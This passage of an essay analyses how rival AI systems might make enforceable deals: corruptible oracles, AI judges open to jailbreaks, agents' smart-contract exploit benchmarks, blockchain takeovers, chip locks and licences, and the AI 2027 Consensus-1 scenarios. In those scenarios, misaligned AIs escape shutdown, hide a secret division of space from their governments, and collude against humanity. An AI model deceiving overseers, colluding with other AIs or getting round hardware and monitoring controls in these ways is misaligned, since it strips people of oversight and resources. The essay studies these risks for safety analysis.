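Even an honest oracle can mislead a contract if one party controls what it measures. The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026) describes an attack on Tectonic, a lending service on the Cronos blockchain. The attacker drove up the price of a token that few people traded, then used it as collateral to borrow $120.4 million. In the data-centre deal, A could similarly tamper with the logs the reporter reads.

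### Oracles that vote

Some contracts replace the single reporter with a vote among holders of a particular digital token, usually with one vote per token. Voters who side with the majority often earn a reward. The designers expect most voters to vote for the truth because each expects the others to do the same.

If the honest voters hold tokens worth 20, A has to acquire slightly more than 20 worth to corrupt such a vote. But A keeps its tokens afterward, so it loses only what they drop in value. If a false report gains A 4.5, the attack is profitable as long as the tokens lose less than 22.5 percent of their value. If the same vote settles ten deals in which A is cheating, A can gain 45, and the attack is profitable even if the tokens become worthless.

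A vote of this kind settled a disputed bet on the prediction site Polymarket in March 2025. As Malwa (2025) reports in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*, people had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with President Trump before April. Polymarket uses an oracle called UMA, which lets anyone propose an answer by posting a $750 bond. If someone challenges the answer, holders of the UMA token vote. The market's estimated probability of "yes" rose from 9 to 100 percent in about a day, and the bet resolved as "yes" even though the two countries had no agreement.

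Many users blamed a single large holder of UMA tokens. ForkLog relayed a claim that this holder had cast 5 million tokens from three accounts, a quarter of all the votes. Traders Union's *Polymarket traders seek refund* put the holder's tokens at over $7 million, about as much as the total bet on the market. A quarter is not a majority, so many other voters must have chosen "yes" too. Some may have misjudged the question, or voted with the large holder because they expected it to win. Polymarket acknowledged that the market had resolved too soon, but defended the voting process and refused refunds.

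Voters can also disagree honestly when the terms are unclear. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei's Time of Death Debated* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Polymarket held up payouts on a $115 million contract about whether Ali Khamenei was "out" as Iran's supreme leader by 28 February. Traders were arguing over the timeline of an attack. A and B could similarly argue over whether an intrusion began before their deal expired.

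### AI judges

An AI judge could read the evidence in a dispute faster than human voters and apply terms that code can't express. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose such a judge for markets in which AI agents hire one another. The contract would hold the payment and set limits on the task, such as how much computing power the agent may use. The judge would check the agent's output against those limits, and the contract would pay only if the output passed. For high-stakes jobs, the agent would also post a deposit, which would go to the victim or an insurance pool if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently.

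Tomašev and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate an AI judge, including by jailbreaking it (wording an input so that the model ignores its rules). They want independent bodies to supply the judges and test them strictly. Like an AI inspector, a judge also has to read material from the parties, who may have planted instructions in it.

The cost-of-corruption condition is hard to meet if A can practise on a copy of the judge. Suppose each attempt to find misleading evidence costs 0.01 and one in 200 succeeds. A can then expect to spend 2, less than the 4.5 it stands to gain, and may be able to reuse the trick. Tomašev and colleagues would hide the details of the market's monitoring from the agents to prevent this, but A and B would each want to inspect the judge before trusting it.

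### The DAO and Terra

The DAO was an investment fund that ran on Ethereum without managers. In 2016 it raised about $150 million, and its investors were to vote on how to invest it. Within months, an attacker drained about $50 million. The code that let investors withdraw money paid them before it updated its record of what they had left, so the attacker could withdraw the same money repeatedly.

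Trying to prove the code correct could have prevented this. An attempt to prove that no investor could withdraw more than their share would have failed and pointed to the mistake, though someone would still have had to think of stating that rule. Under the fund's terms, the code overrode any description in words, so people could argue that the attacker had only used the contract as written. A could make the same argument if it exploited a flaw in its contract with B.

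Proving the code correct would not have helped in Terra's case. Terra was a blockchain with a token called UST that was supposed to be worth one dollar. No dollars backed UST, but anyone could exchange one UST for a dollar's worth of newly created LUNA, Terra's other token. If UST fell to 98 cents, traders could buy it, exchange it and sell the LUNA for a profit. This removed UST from circulation and pushed its price back up.

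The scheme worked only while people wanted LUNA. Exchanging 1,000 UST creates 10 new LUNA when LUNA trades at $100, but 10,000 when it trades at 10 cents, and selling those pushes the price down further. When holders lost confidence in May 2022, the two tokens lost about $45 billion in market value in under a week. The code followed its specification throughout. To rule out the collapse, a proof would have had to cover people's behavior as well as the code, by showing that buyers would always want LUNA.

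A deposit can fail in the same way. If A and B deposit 2.5 in a token that then loses a fifth of its value, the payment for a breach falls to 2 and no longer deters cheating, even though the contract still holds every token. A could also cause the fall by selling a large amount of the token just before it attacks.

Attackers often target something other than the contract's code. In 2026, thieves stole from two cryptocurrency services, Drift and Kelp. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026) attributes the Drift theft to compromised administrative rights and the Kelp theft to compromised systems for verifying messages between blockchains. The Kelp attackers then used the stolen tokens as collateral to borrow about $236 million. A proof about either service's contracts would not have covered the people and computers the attackers exploited.

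### How well AI agents find flaws

Researchers can measure this skill in money, because a flaw in a smart contract often lets an attacker withdraw what the contract holds. They measure it in simulations, on private copies of a blockchain.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues collected 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Together, the ten models they tested produced working attacks on 207 of these. To rule out memorised answers, the researchers also looked separately at contracts attacked after the models' training data ended. On these, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together took a simulated $4.6 million. The researchers then had Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 search 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's search cost $1.22 per contract, or $3,476 in total, so it would barely have made a profit.

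Progress since then has been fast. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (February 2026) reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71 percent at exploiting known flaws, up from 33.3 percent for GPT-5 about six months earlier. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* gives the best scores as 45.6 percent for finding flaws and 41.5 percent for repairing them. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the test and found at least four supposedly serious flaws that nobody could exploit in practice.

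The next month, in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) tested five agents on a harder version, with 22 thefts that happened after every model's release. The best agent spotted 65 percent of the flaws, but no agent could turn any flaw into a profitable attack. Peng, Wu and Zhou concluded that agents could not yet replace human auditors.

That result was soon out of date. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 12 contracts whose flaws had become public after its training data ended. With eight tries at each, it exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million. Among Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, the simulated takings had doubled every 0.7 months, though a few large contracts can dominate the total when there are only 12.

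*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader test, run in June and based on 541 real thefts. It did not include Mythos Preview. The table compares the tests.

| Test | Flaws in the test | Best at finding | Best at exploiting | Best at repairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | about 120 | 45.6% | about 71% | 41.5% |
| Peng and colleagues, March 2026 | 22 | 65% | 0% | not tested |
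| Cheng and colleagues, May 2026 | 12 | not tested | 100% | not tested |
| Huang and colleagues, June 2026 | 541 | 37.5% | 43.7% | about 24% |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the tests used different contracts and rules, and some gave the agents more help than others. For example, agents that had to find a flaw were usually not told where it was, but in Huang and colleagues' test, agents that had to exploit a flaw were told which function contained it.

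Repairs were difficult partly because the contract had to keep working. In Huang and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro's changes stopped 98.9 percent of the attacks, but only 1.1 percent of its repairs also let every legitimate transaction through. GPT-5.5 stopped fewer than half of the attacks but produced a usable repair in 23.4 percent of cases.

### Would AI parties favour attack or defence?

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that an agent able to audit and repair a contract can also exploit it, and calls this a fundamental tension. For A and B, much depends on when they use this skill.

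Before A and B sign, defence has the advantage. Neither party has paid anything in, so B can search the contract for problems for as long as it likes and refuse to sign if it finds one. A thousand searches at $1.22 each would cost about $1,220, which is trivial for an owner of data centres. The data-centre contract is also far simpler than a lending service that interacts with dozens of others, so A and B could probably prove that nobody can take its money except as the terms allow.

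But each party has a reason to keep quiet about a flaw that only it can use. Suppose the contract has one flaw, and each party independently has a 90 percent chance of finding it. The chance that A finds it and B does not is then 9 percent. If B's chance is only 50 percent, A has a 45 percent chance of signing with a secret way to take the deposits. As with an enforcer, B can reduce this risk by insisting on a proof.

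After A and B sign, the advantage shifts to the attacker. The contract stays the same for a year while the models improve, so a flaw that nobody could find in January may be easy to find in November. Outsiders can look for it too, because the code is public. A and B could reduce this risk by using short-term contracts and checking each new one with the latest models.

A and B may be unable to repair the old contract. Huang and colleagues could test repairs on only 94 of their 541 cases, mostly because the other contracts had no way to replace their code. If A and B allow for repairs, they have to decide who may make them. A party that can change the code alone, such as the holder of an administrator's key, can change it to pay itself. If both must agree, A can refuse to fix a flaw that favours it.

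### Validators can freeze, reverse and rewrite

After the DAO theft, the fund's rules kept the attacker from spending the stolen money for several weeks. Ethereum's developers used the time to write new software that moved the money to a contract where investors could reclaim it. In July 2016 most of the people running Ethereum's computers adopted this software. Those who objected kept the old record, in which the attacker still had the money, and their blockchain became known as Ethereum Classic.

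A split of this kind, called a hard fork, duplicates every contract on the blockchain. If Ethereum split during the data-centre deal, A and B would have a copy of their contract on each branch, with separate deposits. The reporter might send its message to only one copy, and the deposits on either branch might become nearly worthless.

Validators can also freeze assets without rewriting the blockchain's history. In May 2025 thieves took $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. According to Digital Money Box's *Blockchain security firm releases Cetus hack post-mortem report*, Sui's validators froze most of it. They did this by ignoring transactions from the thieves' accounts. The thieves still had their keys, but they couldn't move the frozen assets while enough validators refused to process their transactions.

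The Cronos validators went furthest. After the attack on Tectonic in August 2026, they stopped the blockchain, discarded 10,961 blocks and restarted from the last one before the attack. The Block reports that this reversed about $111.2 million of the loss, along with every other transaction in the 1 hour and 54 minutes that the discarded blocks covered. Another $9.19 million had already moved to other blockchains, where the validators could not recover it.

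Daodu (2026) argues in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit* that Bitcoin and Ethereum could not do the same. Both have far more independent participants, and getting enough of them to agree within hours would be difficult. The DAO fork happened when Ethereum was only a year old, but it shows that even a large blockchain's record can change if enough of its users want it to.

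Interventions have become common. *Legitimate Overrides*, a dataset published with a paper by Elem and Talmon, covers 705 thefts and 137 cases in which someone stepped in. Small groups holding emergency keys typically contained the damage in about 30 minutes and protected 2.5 times as much money as votes by token holders, which took days. Contracts that can respond quickly to theft therefore tend to be those a few people can control.

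If A exploited a flaw to take B's deposit, validators might give it back. But A might also persuade them to reverse a deserved penalty by claiming it was a theft. A rewind is also dangerous if the deal includes anything outside the blockchain. If A pays B for a secret and the validators then discard the block with the payment, A has its money back and still knows the secret.

Even a temporary halt to a blockchain can let one party cheat the other. In September 2026 the validators of the Cosmos Hub blockchain stopped it for about 24 hours to contain a theft. In the time-locked swap described earlier, B may have only 24 hours to collect A's coins after A has taken B's. If the blockchain holding A's coins stopped for that day, the coins could return to A before B could claim them.

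A deal on a public blockchain therefore depends on the consent of the people and firms that run the blockchain. They can end the deal without breaking any code, and a government could order those in its jurisdiction to do so. The validators that run the contract can see it, even if the two AIs hide what it is for.

### Taking over a blockchain

A party to a deal could try to control the validators instead of depending on them. On Bitcoin and similar blockchains, computers compete to add blocks by solving puzzles, and users accept the version of the record that took the most computing work. Someone with more than half of the computing power can build a different version in private and publish it once it contains more work than the public one, which cancels transactions that others thought were final. Attackers did this to Ethereum Classic several times in August 2020. An AI with large data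 centres might do the same to a small blockchain whose puzzles suit its chips. Bitcoin would be much harder to attack this way, because its miners use chips designed only for its puzzle.

Ethereum now gives validators influence in proportion to the tokens they have deposited, as do Sui and Cosmos Hub. On blockchains of this type, approving a block typically takes two thirds of the deposits, so anyone with more than a third can prevent approval. Suppose validators have deposited tokens worth 90. If A buys tokens from them at that price, it needs to spend just over 30 to stop transactions and about 60 to approve the ones it chooses. If no validator will sell, A has to add new deposits worth about 45 to stop transactions and 180 to approve them. Heavy buying would also raise the price.

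Blocking the reporter's message is enough for A to cheat in the data-centre deal, because the contract accepts no reports after the year ends. If A attacks B near the end of the year and keeps the message out of the record until the year is over, A gets its deposit of 2.5 back and keeps what it seized. A could not take B's deposit this way, because other computers would reject a transaction that broke the contract's rules.

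The cost-of-corruption condition applies to the whole blockchain here. A would hardly spend 45 to win one small deal, but it might if many of its deals ran on the same blockchain. Some votes are also far cheaper to buy than they should be. White, in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, describes how an attacker spent $20,200 on voting tokens for Neutron, a blockchain that was winding down. That bought enough votes to take control of two applications holding $9.5 million, about 470 times as much. The attacker got away with $1.8 million before validators stopped Neutron and then Cosmos Hub. On Cosmos Hub, the validators moved more of the attacker's tokens to an account controlled by several of the firms that run validators.

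Users can respond to a takeover by splitting off, as Ethereum users did in 2016, and leaving the attacker with tokens that nobody wants. Many blockchains also confiscate the deposits of validators that sign two conflicting records. These measures make an attack more expensive, but they don't deter an AI that steals other validators' keys and risks only their deposits. They also don't help B if the split comes after A has won.

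A and B could avoid public validators by running a small blockchain of their own. Standard methods for reaching agreement over an unreliable network work only if fewer than a third of the validators cheat. With A, B and one neutral validator, a single cheater would be exactly a third of the validators, so A and B need at least two neutral ones. If A cheated and one neutral validator helped it, half the validators would be dishonest and these methods would no longer be guaranteed to work.

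## Enforcing deals over chips, factories and weapons

A smart contract can take a token away from A because owning a token means only that the blockchain's record lists A as the owner, so changing the record transfers the token. But whoever holds a drone or a data centre controls it. If validators record that one of A's data centres now belongs to B, A still controls the building and the power supply, and the machines keep running A's software. The contract for the data-centre deal can pay B 2.5 after a breach, but it can't recover any servers.

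The record therefore needs physical enforcement. A jointly built enforcer could take the servers back by force. The parties could also build a lock into the asset that stops it working for a party that breaks the deal.

### A car that stops for a debtor

The idea of such a lock is older than blockchains. In another essay from 1997, Szabo imagined a car, bought with a bank loan, that starts only for a person with the right cryptographic key. If the owner misses payments for long enough, the bank gains control of the key. The final payment permanently ends the bank's claim. Szabo expected this to cost less than sending someone to take the car back. He also wanted exceptions, so that the lock wouldn't switch off a car doing 75 mph on the freeway. American lenders later fitted many borrowers' cars with devices that block the starter when a payment is late.

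The lock is only part of what makes this plausible. A good mechanic could probably bypass it in an afternoon. Few debtors try, because the police can look for the car, a court can order the debtor to pay, and a car with an unpaid loan is hard to sell. The lock therefore only has to stop people who don't think bypassing it is worth the trouble.

Unlike a bank and a debtor with a car loan, A and B have no court to enforce their deal. A may also be more skilled than the lock's designer, and it can spend months in its own building trying to defeat the lock. A debtor can't use the car to take over the bank, but chips and drones are what A would use to attack B, so a lock that reacts a week after the breach may react too late.

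### Provable contracts

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose "provable contracts" that would enforce rules without a court. These contracts would run on secure hardware inside a device and check every action against a formal rule before the device carries it out. Without a valid proof or signature, a drone would not take off, an AI chip would not run a program and a DNA synthesis machine would not make a sequence. The Airlock of Ciliberto and colleagues makes a similar check on a software agent's emails and payments, but Tegmark and Omohundro want such checks to cover motors and machine tools as well. They also propose higher-level contracts that set how the parties may change the rules, for instance by a vote.

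They would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to AI chips, the factories that make them and the factories' suppliers. The checks would overlap. A terrorist who wanted to spread an engineered virus would have to get past separate locks on the design software, the chips it runs on, the synthesis machine and the drones. For A and B, the rule might be that neither party's drones may fly within ten kilometres of the other's data centres. A drone can measure its own position, so this rule is far easier to formalise than "do not attack".

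If sensors for heat, movement, pressure or electric fields detect tampering, the hardware erases its cryptographic keys, and the device can no longer authorise anything. Some devices might also blow a fuse or destroy the dangerous material they hold. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that this "risks becoming a denial-of-service vector". B could disarm A by heating or shaking A's building enough to set off the sensors. Less sensitive sensors would make it easier for A to open the case undetected. A would also lose devices to ordinary false alarms. If each of 200,000 devices has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm in a year, A would lose about 200 a year even if it never tampered with any.

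Erasing the keys stops A from copying the device's secrets, but A could still tear out the secure module and wire the drone's motors to its own controller. An AI chip is harder to convert because its designers can put the lock on the same piece of silicon as the circuits that do the arithmetic, and nobody can rewire billions of transistors by hand.

A holder that dislikes a lock may also quietly disable it. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was eight zeros.

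### The dispute over proofs about physical things

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) urges extreme scepticism about guarantees of this kind in the near term, and singles out the claims about drones and DNA synthesis machines. A proof about a drone is a proof about a mathematical model of the drone. Dickson argues that, at best, it covers a rough approximation of what the drone will do over a short period. *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the related complaint that, even with a proof, someone must still show that the model matches the world.

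Defenders answer that engineers can choose systems that are easy to verify, so they would not have to prove things about arbitrary machines. One reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes this point and adds that physicists have a complete formal account of the basic laws behind everyday matter. A DNA machine could, for instance, check whether a sequence matches an agreed list of dangerous ones, without having to predict what the sequence does inside a human body.

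The point about design is good, but the point about physics is weaker. Engineers predict how a building or circuit will behave using simplified models rather than fundamental laws, and an attacker can look for what a model leaves out. Omohundro acknowledges this in the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), saying that any security claim holds only against a stated class of attackers. His example is Rowhammer, an attack in which a program accesses computer memory in a pattern that flips bits in neighbouring rows. Every access is legal under the chip's digital rules, so a proof based on those rules wouldn't cover the attack. Omohundro concludes that the proofs must include the physics of the memory chip. A critic could fairly ask how anyone would know when a proof includes enough physics.

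Another commenter, who had worked on provable security in cryptography, recalled that researchers there needed decades to define much simpler properties.

The two camps have bet on a small version of the question. Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubted that anyone would build a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it, and offered ten-to-one odds, which a supporter of the proposal accepted, staking $1,000 against $10,000. Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless someone has verified a design and made at least three copies of it. If someone has, expert lock-pickers get until the end of 2027 to open one. The supporter has since put the chance of meeting the first deadline below 10 percent, because no relevant project had started in the first six months. That is evidence about how much effort people have made more than about what is possible. But a lock has only a few dozen parts and doesn't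 move, while A would be attacking something much more complicated.

### Locks inside AI chips

*Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) argues that technical tools could help rival states cooperate instead of racing to build powerful AI. One candidate, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, gives each AI chip a small second processor that monitors the data going in and out. Both sit inside an enclosure that detects tampering. If someone breaks it open, the device erases its keys and can permanently disable the chip.

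The second processor can report what the chip has been doing, for example how much computation went into a training run. It can also block work that breaks a rule, such as a run above an agreed size or a connection to too many other chips. The guarantees are flexible because the parties can load new rules later, for instance when both A and B sign an update.

A could get around such a lock in several ways. It could use chips made before the locks existed, or make new ones in secret. If it owned 200,000 chips, it could ruin a thousand learning how to open the enclosure and unlock the rest, although B might notice that a thousand had stopped transmitting. A could also split a forbidden job into pieces that each look permitted.

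The hardest problem is misuse within the rules, because a chip can measure the size of a computation but not its purpose. If A may run an approved model on a chip, A can use it to plan a power station or an attack on B's power stations. These locks are therefore much better suited to enforcing a limit on how strong future AIs become than to enforcing a promise to leave the other party alone.

The notes to *Article VII* of a draft treaty published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describe the same choice. The parties can make sure that nobody has the hardware for large training runs, or they can let countries keep chips and monitor what the chips do. Monitoring gives countries a reason to join, because they can keep using existing AI services.

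### Licences that rivals renew for each other

A cruder lock requires the chip to have a valid licence, whatever work it is doing. The licence is a signed message that lets the chip run for a set time or a set number of operations. The chip stops when the licence runs out, so the signers can disable it without access to it by not signing a new licence.

Suppose A's chips run on licences that B must sign to renew, and B's chips run on licences that A must sign. If A attacks, B stops signing, and A's chips stop working when their licences expire. A would attack just after a renewal, so a 30-day licence gives it almost 30 days to win. A one-day licence leaves it very little time, but then a quarrel or a broken cable that lasts two days also shuts down a party that has done nothing wrong.

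Each party also gains power over the other in peacetime, since B could demand a concession from A at every renewal. If A can do the same to B, the threats may cancel out, but not if B has a reserve of unlocked chips and A has none. Giving some of the signing power to neutral holders would weaken such threats, though any shared key involves a trade-off between preventing misuse and preventing obstruction.

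Tampering has the same result as in the other designs, because a chip that has erased its keys can't accept a new licence. A could still try to restore a chip to an earlier state so that it accepts an old licence twice, but the designers can prevent this with a counter that only goes up. A more serious risk is that A's attack captures the machine that holds B's signing key, which would let A renew its own licences indefinitely. B would have to keep the key somewhere A couldn't reach even after its attack had succeeded everywhere else, or split the key among holders in different places.

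### Which assets a deal can govern

Chips are among the easier physical things to control, and the table sets them beside other assets that two AIs might bargain over.

| Asset | What could hold a party to the deal | What a party that breaks the deal can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The blockchain's rules | Very little, unless the validators help |
| Rented cloud computing | The provider closes the account | Keep its past results and rent elsewhere |
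| Chips | Licences, or hardware that runs only approved code | Run until the licence ends, attack the lock, use old chips |
| Factories | Inspectors on site, and suppliers that withhold parts | Keep producing while its stocks last |
| Weapons | Firing codes, inspection and counting | Replace the electronics, or use weapons it never declared |
| Territory | Somebody willing and able to defend it | Stay where it is |

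Cloud computing comes close to a token, because the customer never holds the machines. That makes the provider the real enforcer, and it may owe something to A or B, or one of them may be able to hack it.

According to the notes to *Article VI* of the same draft treaty, AI chips typically last only a few years, while a factory can keep making them for many. A country could join the treaty, build up its chip industry and then leave, so the treaty would restrict sales of chip-making equipment more tightly than sales of chips. Outsiders also have some control over factories that depend on them for equipment. The most advanced factories need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, and a factory that loses access to ASML's spare parts will slow down. An AI that could make everything itself would not be subject to this control.

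States have controlled weapons mainly by counting them. *If You Can't Trust, Then Verify* describes how, for two decades, American inspectors waited outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Counting was enough, with no lock needed, because a missile is large and takes a factory to build. The method would fail for insect-sized drones, and even more so for an engineered virus that fits in a test tube.

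Land cannot be switched off, so a deal over territory lasts only as long as someone can defend the boundary. The same is true of outer space, which the AIs divide among themselves in the most detailed account of a jointly built enforcer.

### Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*

That account comes from two works of fiction written to forecast how events could go. The later one takes its enforcer from the earlier one, so they aren't two independent predictions.

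The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, from April 2025, has two endings, and a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1 appears in both. In one ending, an American AI and a Chinese AI are both misaligned and have heavily armed their countries. They propose peace, to be kept by Consensus-1, a successor that supposedly wants both nations to flourish. They design it and its hardware together, and both countries replace their old chips under international monitoring. Consensus-1's real goals are a compromise between those of its two makers.

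The other ending describes the mechanism more fully. Here the American AI, Safer-4, is aligned and the Chinese one, DeepCent-2, is not. They divide the resources of space roughly according to their power, so Safer-4 gets most of them. They write a public peace treaty as a decoy, and the system that enforces the treaty also enforces their private deal. Consensus-1 must keep enforcing them despite any later orders or attempts to retrain it. New chips can run only Consensus-1, and the two countries replace their old chips with these at a matching pace so that both finish at about the same time.

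The AIs do not have to find every old chip. Once most chips on both sides run Consensus-1, a country that wanted to attack the other would first have to defeat its own machines. In the AI Futures Project's example, a party that breaks the deal when the replacement is 30 percent complete must fight 30 percent of its own infrastructure and all of its rival's at once. It could keep secret data centres, but its converted machines would have a duty to search for them.

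### The scenario of 2026

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario with three AIs. Agent-4 is a misaligned American system that escapes while its makers are shutting it down and spreads to any government willing to run it. Deep-2 is a misaligned Chinese system. Elara-3 is an aligned system that the United States comes to trust.

Agent-4 and the Chinese AI first cooperate without an enforcer. They mix hundreds of thousands of copies of themselves into one organisation. Neither can seize power alone at any point, so each continues to need the other. Mutual need is not enough for the settlement they want with Elara-3 in December 2027, because Elara-3 is improving quickly and may soon be able to defeat them both.

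The three agree to split space. Deep-2 gets 50 percent, Agent-4 gets 25 percent, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining 25 percent for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government. To enforce the split, they design Consensus-1, which will also police a public arms control treaty. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making enough treaty-compliant chips, which can run only Consensus-1, will take nearly a year. The treaty therefore begins with blunter methods:

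1. At the start of 2028, countries switch off about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power. They cut the fast cables between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a new AI on them.
2. Technicians fit large computing clusters with tamper-resistant devices that show auditors whether a server is training an AI. The cables can then go back in.
3. The first treaty-compliant chips arrive by spring, and Consensus-1 starts work.
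4. By the end of the year it runs on most AI chips. A speed limit on AI development replaces the ban.

Elara-3 tells the White House everything. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their host governments about the treaty but leave out the division of space. Most of the signing governments therefore help build an enforcer without knowing one of its two main jobs.

When the work is done, the AIs are fairly but not entirely certain that Consensus-1 has the intended goals, and there is little more they can do about it. The enforcer turns out to be impartial and the split holds. The author writes that the deal could also plausibly have collapsed, and that the version in which it holds was easier to model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, finds the story a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he adds that similar turns happen quite often in the project's war games.

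### Testing the scenario's assumptions

The year of manufacturing would be just long enough if the world's stock of AI computing power doubled in that time. The year's output would then equal everything that existed before, so factories that made only treaty-compliant chips from the first day would bring those chips to half of the total by the last. But that leaves no time to design the chip, let every party examine it and adapt the factories. The notes to *Article V* of the draft treaty cite an estimate of about four years for new chips that outsiders can monitor securely, and give a hoped-for one or two years for retrofitting existing chips. Superhuman engineers might greatly shorten the design work, but the scenario assumes that they have not yet transformed manufacturing.

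A chip design that all parties trust would also be new. According to *If You Can't Trust, Then Verify*, the United States and Russia never agreed on one in decades of arms control talks, because each feared that the other's spies would secretly add something to it. The scenario leaves open whether superhuman AIs would be better at inspecting a chip or at hiding things in it.

The months of shutdown look less secure than the story suggests. Intelligence agencies hope to keep undeclared computing below 5 percent of the world's total. A hidden 5 percent would hardly matter in an ordinary year, but with 90 percent of computing switched off, it would equal half of the 10 percent still running openly. The hidden chips would also still have their fast cables.

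An AI that runs on most chips may also not control most weapons. In *AI 2027*, large AIs in data centres direct the robots over the internet, but a robot that loses its connection falls back on a smaller AI in its own body. A party could therefore disconnect its forces from the network and fight using their onboard AIs. Agent-4's biological weapons need no AI chips once they exist, and the scenario relies on a huge American surveillance effort to deal with them.

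If the chips can run only Consensus-1 exactly as its makers wrote it, nobody can fix a mistake without making new chips, but if they accept signed updates, whoever controls the signatures can change the enforcer. This makes it a problem that the AIs are unsure about Consensus-1's goals.

The terms of the settlement are odd too. Shortly before the talks, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over at only 10 percent, yet they get 75 percent of space. In Fearon's model, a side with a 90 percent chance of winning would accept a quarter of the prize only if it expected a war to do it damage worth at least 65 percent of everything at stake. The scenario's explanation is that Elara-3 is horrified by the deaths a war would cause and would rather have a smaller share than risk losing everything, while its opponents fear neither. This explanation is coherent, but it means the split mostly reflects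 how frightening each side can be.

### The handover

For a while after signing, the enforcer is too weak to restrain the parties' old forces. The strength model gives a rough idea of how long this lasts. Suppose A and B convert the same share *f* of their machines, and converted machines defend whichever party is under attack. With strengths of 60 and 40, A can attack with 60(1 − *f*) against a defense of 60*f* + 40, so it can win until *f* reaches one sixth.

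That assumes A's converted machines can fight back. They are in A's buildings and run on A's electricity, so A may turn them off. A then loses their help but doesn't have to fight them, and it can win until *f* reaches one third.

| Strengths of A and B | Share to convert before A can't win | The same, if A can switch off converted machines on its own land |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | none | none |
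| 60 and 40 | 17% | 33% |
| 80 and 20 | 38% | 75% |

In this model, equal rivals are safe from the start, but very unequal ones become safe only late in the changeover. In the bottom row, B remains exposed until three quarters of all machines have changed over. Every step also makes an attack less promising, so if A intends to betray B, it should do so early. B knows this and may refuse to begin.

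Converting the most important machines first shortens the dangerous period, as *AI 2027* suggests. A single converted air-defence system may be worth more to B than a thousand converted office servers. It also helps to put the new chips where A can't cut the power, for example at neutral sites, though A would then be handing over the buildings as well as the software.

Small steps address a different danger, that one side will attack while the other's machines are switched off for replacement. If A and B each have 50 units and B switches everything off at once, B can't defend itself. If B converts a tenth at a time, it never falls below 45 units, and with a hundredth at a time it never falls below 49.5. A then gains almost nothing by attacking in the middle of a step. A also risks little by being honest, because it can stop as soon as B fails to do its part.

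Splitting a handover into many small steps slows it down, because each step needs its own inspection. A slow handover gives each side longer to improve a secret AI or fill a hidden data centre. The parties would want the steps to follow each other quickly, which is hard if the chips take a year to make.

Some assets can't be given up gradually. If A has only one factory that can make advanced chips, it can't hand over control in small steps. A stock of engineered virus is even harder to deal with, since destroying nine tenths of it leaves A with nearly the same threat. A and B would need to give up comparable assets at the same moment, with inspectors already in place. A deposit could deter A from cheating only if A valued the deposit more than winning.

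## What such deals would mean for people

A binding deal removes the risk that A and B will betray each other, but that risk may have protected people outside the deal. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* includes "AI checks and balances", in which people might use some AIs to criticise, supervise and even rewrite others. This arrangement could be safe even if no single AI was. It works only if the checking AI gains nothing by siding with the AI it checks, and an enforceable deal could give it a share of the proceeds.

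### When rivals can trust each other

Suppose two AIs, A and B, each have a strength of 30, people have 40, and the larger total always wins. Neither AI can overpower people alone, but together they can. They would then have all 100 to divide. If neither can hold the other to a deal, they expect to fight over it. Suppose that fight would destroy 60 and each AI is equally likely to win what remains. Each can then expect 20, less than the 30 it has now, so both leave people alone. If an enforcer guarantees an equal split, each would get 50, and attacking people becomes worthwhile.

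A and B divide everything between them, including the 40 that belonged to people. Human rivals have made deals like this. European powers that had fought each other for centuries met in Berlin in 1884 to agree on rules for claiming African land, and they invited no African ruler.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that twenty superintelligences (AIs far more capable than people) with different goals would naturally end up cooperating with each other but not with humanity, because people can't reason reliably about such AIs' code and so can't join deals that depend on it. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI that is supposed to check another AI's design approves the design because it contains a new AI that will visibly divide the universe between the two. A commenter on *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* compares people to the leader of a developing country who tries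 to play two industrial powers against each other. The powers communicate better with each other than with the leader, and they see through the scheme.

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Yudkowsky, disputes the idea that people could not check what such AIs produce, arguing that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. This is true of formal proofs, but much less so of trained neural networks.

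### Deals that include people

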